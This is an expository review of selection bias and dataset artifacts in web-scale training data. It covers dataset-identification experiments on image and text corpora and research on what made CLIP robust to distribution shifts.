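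If an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on its label, even among identical inputs, the model learns the wrong relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a model learns from online reviews to predict whether diners will like a restaurant, given its description. At one kind of restaurant, 80% of diners are satisfied, but only 2% of satisfied diners write a review, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Out of 1,000 diners, 16 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied ones post reviews, so about 44% of the reviews are favourable. Training on a billion such reviews instead of a thousand would make the model's estimate more precise, but it would still be about 44% instead of 80%.

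If dissatisfied diners are five times as likely as satisfied ones to write reviews at every restaurant, the model can still rank restaurants correctly, as the Facebook survey could rank states. Anyone who knows the ratio can also correct the odds. The harm is greater when the ratio varies with the input. If customers of restaurant chains are especially likely to complain online, the model will underrate chains and rank them too low. The bias from Gardner and colleagues' selective rejection also depends on the input. With a rejection probability of r, it changes the odds by a factor of 1/(1 − r) only where the word in question occurs.

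Whether selection depends on the label can depend on the model's inputs. The Facebook survey had too many college graduates, who were more likely to have had a vaccine. An analyst who knows each respondent's education can correct for this by giving graduates less weight. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Unless many respondents gave wrong answers, people who took part must have been more likely to have had a vaccine than people of the same race and education who did not. Bradley and colleagues suggest partisanship and rural residence as possible reasons, and the Census Bureau weighted for neither.

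The same distinction helps to explain why image recognition models learn shortcuts even when the labels are right. Photographers take many more pictures of cows on grass than of cows on beaches. "Cow" is the correct label in both places, but the chance that a picture with a given background shows a cow depends on where photographers chose to point their cameras. This selection can therefore mislead a model that uses only part of the picture, even though it is harmless for a model that uses all of it. More data can help by supplying more exceptions. If one cow picture in 10,000 shows a beach, a collection of 10,000 cow pictures contains about one such picture, and a collection of 100 million contains about 10,000. These are still only 0.01% of the cow pictures, so whether a model learns to look at the cow depends on how much getting them right reduces its training loss.

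A language model is less protected from selection bias because its label is the next token, so almost any filter that examines the text selects on labels. If developers discard every page that contains a certain word, the remaining text is evidence that the word never follows any context. Collecting a larger corpus under the same rule would strengthen that misleading evidence.

### Who is missing from web data

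Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made the best-known argument that the size of a web corpus does not guarantee diversity. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, draw on it to list groups that a crawl may miss altogether. These include people who rely on radio for information, people who use the internet on mobile phones without producing pages that a crawler can read, and speakers of languages with little written material online. This is a serious problem for the dilution argument, because every web source depends on people who publish online, and pooling more sources cannot remove the bias toward those people.

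Diaz and Madaio mainly criticize scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size or the size of its training data. They argue that a performance measure reflects the people whose data went into the test. As datasets grow, they include more communities, which may disagree about what counts as a good answer. A single curve can then rise while the model gets worse by some communities' standards. They give the example of India, where caste and religion matter to fairness in ways that measures derived from American anti-discrimination law do not capture.

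This disagreement about standards would remain even if a dataset included everyone, so it is not an artifact in the sense of a regularity produced by data collection. A defender of scaling laws can also fairly reply that a next-token loss curve describes how well a model predicts text, not what each community values. But a defender who says this can no longer infer from a falling loss that the model is better for everybody.

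Diaz and Madaio's evidence that harm grows with scale is mixed. Several of the results they cite, including lower truthfulness and more toxic language in larger models, concern model size, not dataset size. They also cite the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model makes it worse at each of them, but they attribute this to limited capacity, which suggests that a larger model would suffer less from it. The most relevant result is from *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024). As Diaz and Madaio report it, models trained on larger versions of LAION, a web collection of captioned images, were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals. Collections of different sizes also differ in content, so this does not establish that size was the cause, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if harmful associations simply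 faded as data grew.

### The strong form and the modest form

The strong form of the view that the web is one more biased dataset implies that size never helps. Meng's own comparison contradicts this. He asks whether to trust a survey that approaches 1% of the population and gets a 60% response rate, or an administrative dataset that covers 80%. The large dataset gives the smaller error unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's, or about 13 times if it covers only 50%. More data also improve the result in the examples of the birdwatcher's photographs, the ranking of states and the rare cows on beaches. Even Diaz and Madaio's argument assumes that larger datasets include more communities.

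The modest form of the argument is that a larger dataset covers more cases, but curation determines which correlations remain. A crawl ten times as large will probably contain more dialects, more unusual scenes and more exceptions to any shortcut. But it will not correct the odds where people or filters select examples based on the label. To correct those, developers have to change what they collect, what they keep or how they weight it. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining data.

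Reweighting is limited because the ideal weight for an example is the inverse of its probability of entering the dataset, and nobody knows these probabilities for web pages. Very unequal weights also increase the error unless they reduce ρ enough to compensate. Curation can also add artifacts. If the modest form is right, two teams that crawl the same web but filter it differently should produce recognisably different datasets, even at a billion images each.

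## Whether large web datasets can be told apart

Torralba and Efros introduced the "Name That Dataset" exercise in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets, all then widely used in vision research, an image came from. Its accuracy was well above the one in twelve expected from guessing, which they attributed to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing. They also found that a model trained to recognise cars, for example, could do well on new images from its own dataset but poorly on images from another.

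The reasoning behind the test is simple. With two datasets of equal size, a classifier is a rule that assigns some kinds of image, A, to the first dataset and all other images to the second. If P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of the two datasets that fall in A, the classifier's accuracy is

½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)].

If datasets are random samples of the same world, every kind of image is equally common in each, and a classifier's accuracy stays at chance, which is 50% for two datasets and 33.3% for three. An accuracy of 85% on two datasets means that some kind of image is 70 percentage points more common in one than in the other. This figure is a lower bound, since a better classifier might find a larger difference. The accuracy alone does not show what the difference is.

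### The test on web-scale images

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the exercise with three collections that developers use for pretraining. YFCC contains 100 million photographs from Flickr. CC contains 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp contains about a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a standard image network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the correct source 84.7% of the time. They then tried all 20 three-dataset combinations from a group of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them.

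People find the task much harder. Liu and He recruited 20 volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, and let them browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. A network with 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, reached 72.4%.

A network that small can't store three million images, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Liu and He also tested this by training the network to distinguish three "pseudo-datasets" drawn at random from YFCC, which had no real differences between them. With 1,000 images in each, the network learned the arbitrary labels perfectly but scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. With 100,000 in each, it could not learn the labels of its training images. On the real datasets, by contrast, accuracy on new images rose with larger training sets and with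 random crops and distortions of the training images, which make memorising harder. With 10,000 images per dataset, the crops and distortions raised accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4%.

The network had therefore found general differences between the datasets. Liu and He tried to rule out trivial ones, such as the marks left by image compression, by adding noise or blur to every image before training. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces, but conceded that they didn't know what it used.

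### What distinguishes the datasets

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what was left. Their baseline classifier, trained on the original images, was 82.0% accurate, slightly below Liu and He's because it was trained for less time.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
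|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Caption of one paragraph | 66.1% |
| Caption of one sentence | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

These kinds of information overlap, so the figures don't divide the signal into separate parts. The caption result is the most informative because the classifier received only text that another model had written from the images, so it could not directly detect compression marks or camera noise. It still did almost twice as well as guessing. The captions could carry some low-level information if, for instance, the captioning model described blurry images more vaguely, but this seems unlikely to account for a gain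 of 30 points.

YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has many products on white backgrounds, and CC has some of both. Zeng and colleagues attribute these differences to how the datasets were assembled. YFCC comes from Flickr, where users upload landscapes and personal photographs. DataComp's developers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and images that CLIP judged to match their captions, a criterion that favours pictures containing text.

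### The resolution rebuttal

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that classifiers mostly detect the original size of the images. DataComp has many small images, and CC has many around 640 pixels across. Networks usually need inputs of one size, here 224 by 224 pixels, so software enlarges the small images and shrinks the large ones. Enlarging an image blurs it because the software has to fill in missing pixels, while shrinking one leaves it sharp. The resized images therefore still carry traces of their original size.

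Saleknia and Sabokrou first tested three networks on computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks had been trained to separate YFCC, CC and DataComp, with accuracies of 84% to 87%. Given 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the textures measured 640 by 640 pixels, the networks assigned about half to CC. In the second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels across and then enlarged it to 224, which weakens the traces, and accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. In the third, they shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original from the result. Networks given only these differences reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than on the images themselves.

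According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, the noise and blur that Liu and He added do not remove such traces. They compare the search for a clean test to whac-a-mole, because a classifier trained to name datasets will use any remaining difference, however superficial. They instead avoid training on dataset names. They passed the images through DINOv2, a vision network trained to represent differently cropped, scaled and coloured versions of a picture in similar ways, so its representations should depend mainly on content. A standard algorithm then sorted the images into three clusters without being given their sources.

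Even with the most favourable matching of clusters to datasets, only 46.95% of images fell in the right cluster. With five datasets, 31.47% did, compared with 20% expected by chance. The same method sorted CIFAR-10, a collection of small object photographs, into its ten categories with 81.8% accuracy. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on CIFAR-10 but not on the web datasets, and a differently trained network gave nearly the same result. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that web datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He's figure suggests.

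### How much of the difference is resolution

The texture experiment shows that the networks had learned to use resolution, but it tested them only on images with nothing else to use. The other two experiments are less clear than they seem. Accuracy of about 70% after double resizing is still more than twice chance. The remainders in the third experiment contain the fine detail that shrinking destroys, including edges, lettering and surface texture, so they still include some of the image's content. Liu and He had also shrunk images further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still obtained 78.4% accuracy, though with a hundred times as many training images. At 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 68.4%.

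Clustering has a different weakness, which is that it finds the largest divisions in the data, and these may not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, but only the animals in the first wear collars. An algorithm that forms two clusters will probably separate cats from dogs, which gives 50% accuracy at telling the datasets apart. A classifier trained to look for collars would be right every time, and collars are part of an image's content.

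As a check on their method, Saleknia and Sabokrou sharpened DataComp images with software and tested whether the method could distinguish them from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, as they hoped, since the content was the same. But a simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 76.61%, so the features contained the difference and clustering missed it. The method could miss a difference in content in the same way.

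The choice of DINOv2 also favours the conclusion. Training it to treat a close-up of a paw and a picture of the whole dog as equivalent makes it less sensitive to resolution, but also to framing, which is one way DataComp's product shots differ from Flickr photographs. DINOv2 also learned what counts as similar from 142 million curated web images. It may represent poorly whatever those images lacked, which would make it a weak test of whether datasets with the same gaps differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their analysis could miss such differences.

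Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on DINOv2 features to tell images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, and it reached 66.9% accuracy. Traces of resolution contributed an unknown amount to this, as the sharpening test shows. However, Zeng and colleagues obtained between 62% and 70% from captions, object boxes and object maps, which contain no pixels from the original images. The rebuttal is therefore right that 84.7% overstates the difference in content, but 47% probably understates it. A figure between 60% and 70% fits both sets of experiments better.

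Resolution is an artifact in the sense used here because it comes from how people collected and stored the images. If most of the small images in a pooled dataset show products, a model can learn to treat blur as evidence that an image shows a product. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a similar risk in chest X-rays, where classifiers identified the source mainly from the brightness and texture of pixels and hardly at all from anatomy. It warns that a model may misdiagnose unusual images if a disease appears in its training data with only a narrow range of brightness. Any reliable sign of an image's source, even a superficial one, also lets a model keep that source's artifacts, which pooling would otherwise dilute.

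### Same crawl, different filters

YFCC, CC and DataComp come from different parts of the web, so some difference between them is unsurprising. DataComp and LAION, another collection in Liu and He's study, are harder to tell apart. Both start from Common Crawl, and the developers of both used CLIP to select images that match their captions. Of the 20 trios, the four that contain both datasets had the lowest accuracies, between 62.8% and 72.1%. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so the networks had little success in separating them. Similar filters applied to the same crawl seem to produce similar datasets.

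The best evidence about different filters comes from text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compares seven open corpora for training language models: C4, RefinedWeb, DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. All seven come from Common Crawl, and their developers cleaned it in similar ways, though only some used a trained model to select better text. For C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose developers used no such model, a classifier identified the source of single documents with 74.8% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. With DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 added, accuracy was 60.7%, where chance is 20%. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb, while the classifier reached 87.4%.

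Formatting accounts for a large part of this difference. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, classification accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. When they had a language model rewrite the documents, accuracy was 83.2% if the rewriting kept the format, 79.5% if the instructions did not specify a format, and 66.0% if the instructions discouraged formatting. A classifier given only word counts, without word order or layout, reached 63.5%. The corpora also differ in topic. Those whose developers used a model to select text contain much less advertising than the other three.

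DCLM-Baseline is the easiest corpus to recognise, and the classifier separated it from each of the other six with at least 97% accuracy. Much of this accuracy probably comes from the program its developers used to extract text, which often inserts blank lines between sentences. The choice of extraction software can therefore make a corpus more recognisable than the topics of its pages do.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of filtering, because the corpora also come from crawls on different dates. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019 and DolmaCC from crawls between 2020 and 2023. But this pair was the hardest of all 21 to separate, at 69.4%, so dates do not seem to be the main reason the corpora can be told apart.

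FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu provide a cleaner test. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a trained model rated as educational, so every document in it also passed through FineWeb's extraction and earlier filters. The classifier told the two apart with 78.1% accuracy. Perfect accuracy is impossible because some FineWeb documents are also in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb's total, so a classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would be right about all the FineWeb-Edu documents and roughly 91% of the FineWeb ones, or about 96% overall. A single selection step was therefore enough to produce most of the separation a classifier could detect.

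### Fingerprints in the output of models

A language model can reproduce the features that distinguish its training corpus from others. Mansour and Heckel generated text from single-token prompts with three language models, each trained on only one of RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained only on the original corpora then identified which corpus each model had been trained on from its generated text with 89.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 89.8% it achieved on original documents. Since the classifier had never seen text from these models, it must have relied on features that the models had copied from their training data.

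The fingerprint remains detectable after some further training. Two of the models also had versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy in distinguishing the two corpora was 99.0% on original documents, 97.4% on text from the original models and 89.1% on text from the fine-tuned ones. Mansour and Heckel also used the method to estimate roughly the proportions of books, code and other sources in a model's training data, though it confused C4 with other Common Crawl text.

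Zeng and colleagues also trained an image generator on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp, and a new classifier was 77.6% accurate at identifying which generator had produced an image. This is somewhat weaker evidence, because the classifier could have used quirks of the individual generators. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.1% accuracy in identifying which of five commercial chat models had written a response. This evidence is also limited, because the models differ in much more than their pretraining data, so their recognisable styles cannot be attributed to web filtering alone.

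### What separability shows

If two datasets differ, at most one of them can be a representative sample of the world. All 21 pairs of the seven text corpora were separable, so at least six of the corpora are unrepresentative even of the web text they all come from. The test cannot show which corpus, if any, is representative. Being unrepresentative is not always a fault, since FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted an unrepresentative corpus.

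Accuracy is also a poor measure of harm. If one dataset had a small watermark on every image, a classifier could separate it perfectly from an otherwise identical dataset, though the watermark might not affect any task. If two text corpora were identical except that 1% of the documents in one were in a dialect missing from the other, the best possible classifier would be right only about 50.5% of the time, by the formula above. But a model trained on the corpus without the dialect might be useless to people who speak it.

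Tests of trained models give more direct evidence that differences between datasets hurt performance. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on each corpus and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on C4 scored 30.5 on new text from C4 but 54.8 on DCLM-Baseline, where a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 32.3. A model trained on an equal mixture, with the same total amount of text, came second on every corpus and first on two outside benchmarks. Liu and He likewise found that an image model trained on six pooled datasets had the lowest average error across them. Pooling therefore helps, which supports the case for broad data. But some of the increase in perplexity on other corpora may come from unfamiliar line breaks, which matter little to someone who wants a correct answer.

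Failure to separate two datasets would prove even less. The classifier may be too weak. On C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, a much larger language model raised Mansour and Heckel's accuracy from 73% to 82% with the same training data. Even if no classifier could separate two datasets, they might share the same biases. For example, no classifier can distinguish Liu and He's pseudo-datasets, which are random portions of YFCC, but each consists entirely of pictures that people chose to put on Flickr.

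## What made CLIP robust

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on several variants of ImageNet that had caused trouble for earlier models, and it lost far less accuracy than those models had. Models trained on ImageNet had done well on images similar to their training data and poorly on others, and CLIP should have shown the same pattern if the web were only one more biased dataset. The result is probably the best-known practical evidence in favour of broad data, but CLIP may have done well either because it learned fewer artifacts than earlier models or because its training data included more of the kinds of image that appear in the tests.

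### Effective robustness

ImageNet has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set, collected by repeating ImageNet's original process with small differences in the crowdsourcing. Most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do equally well on both. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points. Other variants contain images that differ more from ImageNet's. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 categories, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects at odd angles against random backgrounds.

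The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to correct for this. Researchers take a group of baseline models, usually trained on ImageNet, and fit a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on ImageNet. For a model f,

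effective robustness = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)),

where β is the line's prediction. The relationship is straight only after each accuracy a has become a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The prediction for a model with ImageNet accuracy x is therefore

logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b,

with w and b chosen to fit the baseline models. Suppose that baseline models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2, and that a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy scores 69%. Its effective robustness is 6 points. The advantage is largest in zero-shot use and tends to shrink when developers fine-tune CLIP on one dataset.

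Training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy on both tests but leaves it on the same line as models trained on the full dataset. More images of the same kind therefore improve accuracy but not effective robustness, which agrees with Gardner and colleagues' formula for selective rejection. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports that most of the accurate models well above the line were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, but that some models trained on extra data gained no effective robustness.

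### Five candidate causes

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions. OpenAI's researchers had already found that CLIP's architecture and size made no difference to its robustness, and the experiments with random fractions of datasets had ruled out the number of images.

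Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and category labels to isolate the effect of captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and an earlier release of ImageNet included their web addresses. They used these addresses to retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images, and named the collection ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the name of the image's category in 94% of cases. The researchers then trained some models on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and others on the same images with ordinary category labels.

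On most of the shifted tests, both groups of models followed the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Training on captions also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, from 48.7% for the classifier trained on labels to 31.5% for the best model trained on the Flickr text. Half a million captions may be too few to learn much from language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

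Fang and colleagues also took a dataset on which CLIP becomes robust, about 15 million pictures from the Flickr collection YFCC, and removed as much of the language as possible. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, to represent two distorted copies of a picture in similar ways. They then gave a picture an ImageNet label if its title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the resulting 1.7 million or so labelled pictures.

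| Training method on YFCC | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from word matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

On average, both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests. A model can therefore become about as robust as CLIP without learning from sentences. However, captions still supplied the labels and helped determine which pictures were in the dataset, which included only pictures with English titles or descriptions. The experiment doesn't establish that 15 million pictures without any text would have worked as well.

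Prompts affected accuracy but not robustness. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with different category names and surrounding text, including random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are equally accurate on both test sets. The contrastive loss did not explain the gains either, since several models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness.

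The remaining candidate was the training distribution, which direct evidence also supported. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both consist of Flickr pictures, so the difference cannot be due to the website. ImageNet's creators searched for pictures of particular categories and had people check them, while YFCC contains whatever users chose to upload. As with FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, selection from a common source was enough to produce datasets with different properties, and here the difference also affected how well models performed on new images.

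### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether combining web sources makes models more robust, as it should if robustness comes from a broad distribution. They used six sources of captioned images: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million images from each. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced much the same line. The sources differed on the other tests, and none was always best. For example, Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

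Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The line for these models fell between the lines for the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it gradually from one to the other. When they used all 30 million images, the line stayed in the middle. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same result as training one model on an equal mixture. On each test, a model trained on both sources was therefore less robust than a model trained only on the better source for that test.

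They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Each dataset has two classes, which differ along some direction θ, and a classifier trained on the dataset learns that direction with some error. Let z(a) convert an accuracy a into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For two test sets with directions θ₁ and θ₂ and signal-to-noise ratios r₁ and r₂,

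z(acc₂) / z(acc₁) ≈ [r₂ cos(θ₂, θ)] / [r₁ cos(θ₁, θ)],

where each cosine measures how closely the training direction matches a test direction. The quantity of training data cancels out, which is why models trained on different amounts of the same data fall on one line. Training on a mixture gives a weighted average of the two directions, so the ratio for the mixture lies between the ratios for its sources.

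Suppose that photographs have a direction of 0° and sketches a direction of 60°, and that both tests are equally noisy. A source at 0° has a ratio of cos 60° / cos 0°, or 0.5, so a model that scores 84% on photographs scores 69% on sketches. A source at 30° has a ratio of 1, so a model that scores 84% on photographs also scores 84% on sketches. If the two sources have equally strong signals, an equal mixture of them has a direction of 15° and a ratio of 0.73, so a model that scores 84% on photographs scores about 77% on sketches.

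Pooling sources weakens the artifacts of each, but it can also weaken whatever made the best source useful, which qualifies the dilution argument. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may still prefer the mixture, because it avoids the worst result on every test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. They also prove that filtering data with a more robust classifier improves robustness in their simplified model. It is still unknown whether the proof's conditions hold for real web data, such as LAION with its CLIP-based filter.

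### Close matches to the test images

Attributing CLIP's robustness to its training distribution leaves open which properties of that distribution mattered. One possible explanation is that web data contain the test images or very similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates there, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

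To measure how much such images contributed, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without them. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing repeated or very similar pictures, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity using an existing CLIP model's representations of the images. The deletions went well beyond near-duplicates of the test images, reaching 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch.

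The retrained model scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% before the deletions. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy of about 68%, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches accounted for only about 5 points of the roughly 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, similar deletions reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, and on the four other tests the effect was negligible.

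However, many sketches remained in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted the most similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of cats and horses could stay. CLIP might have learned from these how sketches depict animals and combined this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility and did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style.

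### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers ran that test in a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They call the problem domain contamination. A domain is a style or type of image, such as photographs or renditions, and training data are contaminated if they contain the domain that a test was meant to keep unseen, even if they contain no copies of the test images. The researchers classed an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings. They put mixed cases and images that were mainly text in a third group.

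Researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to each style belonged there. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. With looser thresholds, the estimates were 13.9% and 1.2%. The 2023 study had deleted close matches to all six test sets from its dataset, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

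The researchers then trained CLIP on the 57 million LAION images that their classifier confidently identified as natural. For comparison, they trained other CLIP models on a random LAION sample of the same size and on versions of the natural set in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong style.

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
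|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained with them, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The relative loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing drawings.

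Renditions were enough to restore the lost accuracy, even without the ambiguous pictures that the strict classifier had also excluded, such as collages and photographs with large stylised elements. The training set in the second row of the table contained only images that the classifiers had confidently assigned to one of the two styles, and training on it still gave slightly better results on renditions than training on the random sample. This makes it unlikely that losing the ambiguous pictures caused much of the drop in accuracy.

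When CLIP was trained only on photographs, its performance on renditions fell to a level similar to that of ImageNet models. This contradicts the most natural reading of the 2023 study, that CLIP had learned features general enough to work on a new style. Photographs still taught the model something about drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

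The results were different on test sets of photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them), the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage on these tests.

### The choice of baseline test

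Some of that advantage may come from the way researchers measure it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out that ImageNet accuracy is a natural baseline for models trained on ImageNet but not for models trained on other data. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when they predicted it from accuracy on a test set made from YFCC pictures.

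The reason is that a model tends to do worse on a baseline test that does not match its training data. Its predicted accuracy on the shifted test is then low as well, which makes its actual accuracy look impressive. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy from two baseline tests at once, one for each training set:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests. With this correction, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of models trained on YFCC fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

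The second baseline also made the predictions much more accurate. Among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 28% of the variation in ImageNet-Sketch scores, while the two baselines together explained 94%. Adding any predictor improves the fit somewhat, but this improvement is very large for one extra parameter and 107 models. The correction also reduced the average advantage of other researchers' LAION-trained models, which were not used in the fit, from 22.6 points to 1.3.

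Models trained on LAION are still much more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than models trained on ImageNet, which matters to someone who needs to sort sketches. The correction removes the part of this advantage that accuracy on LAION's own images already predicts. Since at least 7.9% of LAION consists of renditions, a test set drawn from it probably contains many of them too, so the correction may remove the benefit of having seen drawings. If so, Shi and colleagues and the 2024 study describe the same fact in different ways. They also acknowledge that ImageNet's variants may now be familiar to models trained on web data.

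### What captions contribute

Several papers give captions more credit than Fang and colleagues did, though they use "robustness" to mean different things. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) disagrees with Fang and colleagues less than its title suggests, because it counts a model as caption-supervised even if the model learned only from labels that a program made by searching the captions for category names. Fang and colleagues used essentially the same method on YFCC to remove language from the training. Feuer and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly "by indirect means", as a way of filtering and labelling images.

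Their experiments on 100 ImageNet categories support this. An ordinary classifier trained on 259,000 images with human labels scored 83.4% on the standard test and averaged 39.5% on four shifted tests. Adding 454,000 LAION images, labeled by searching their captions, left accuracy on the standard test at 83.3% but raised the shifted average to 54.6%. A model trained with CLIP's method on the same combined data scored 53.0% on the standard test and averaged 29.6% on the shifted ones. Two of the four shifted tests consist of sketches and other renditions, so LAION's drawings may have contributed much of the gain.

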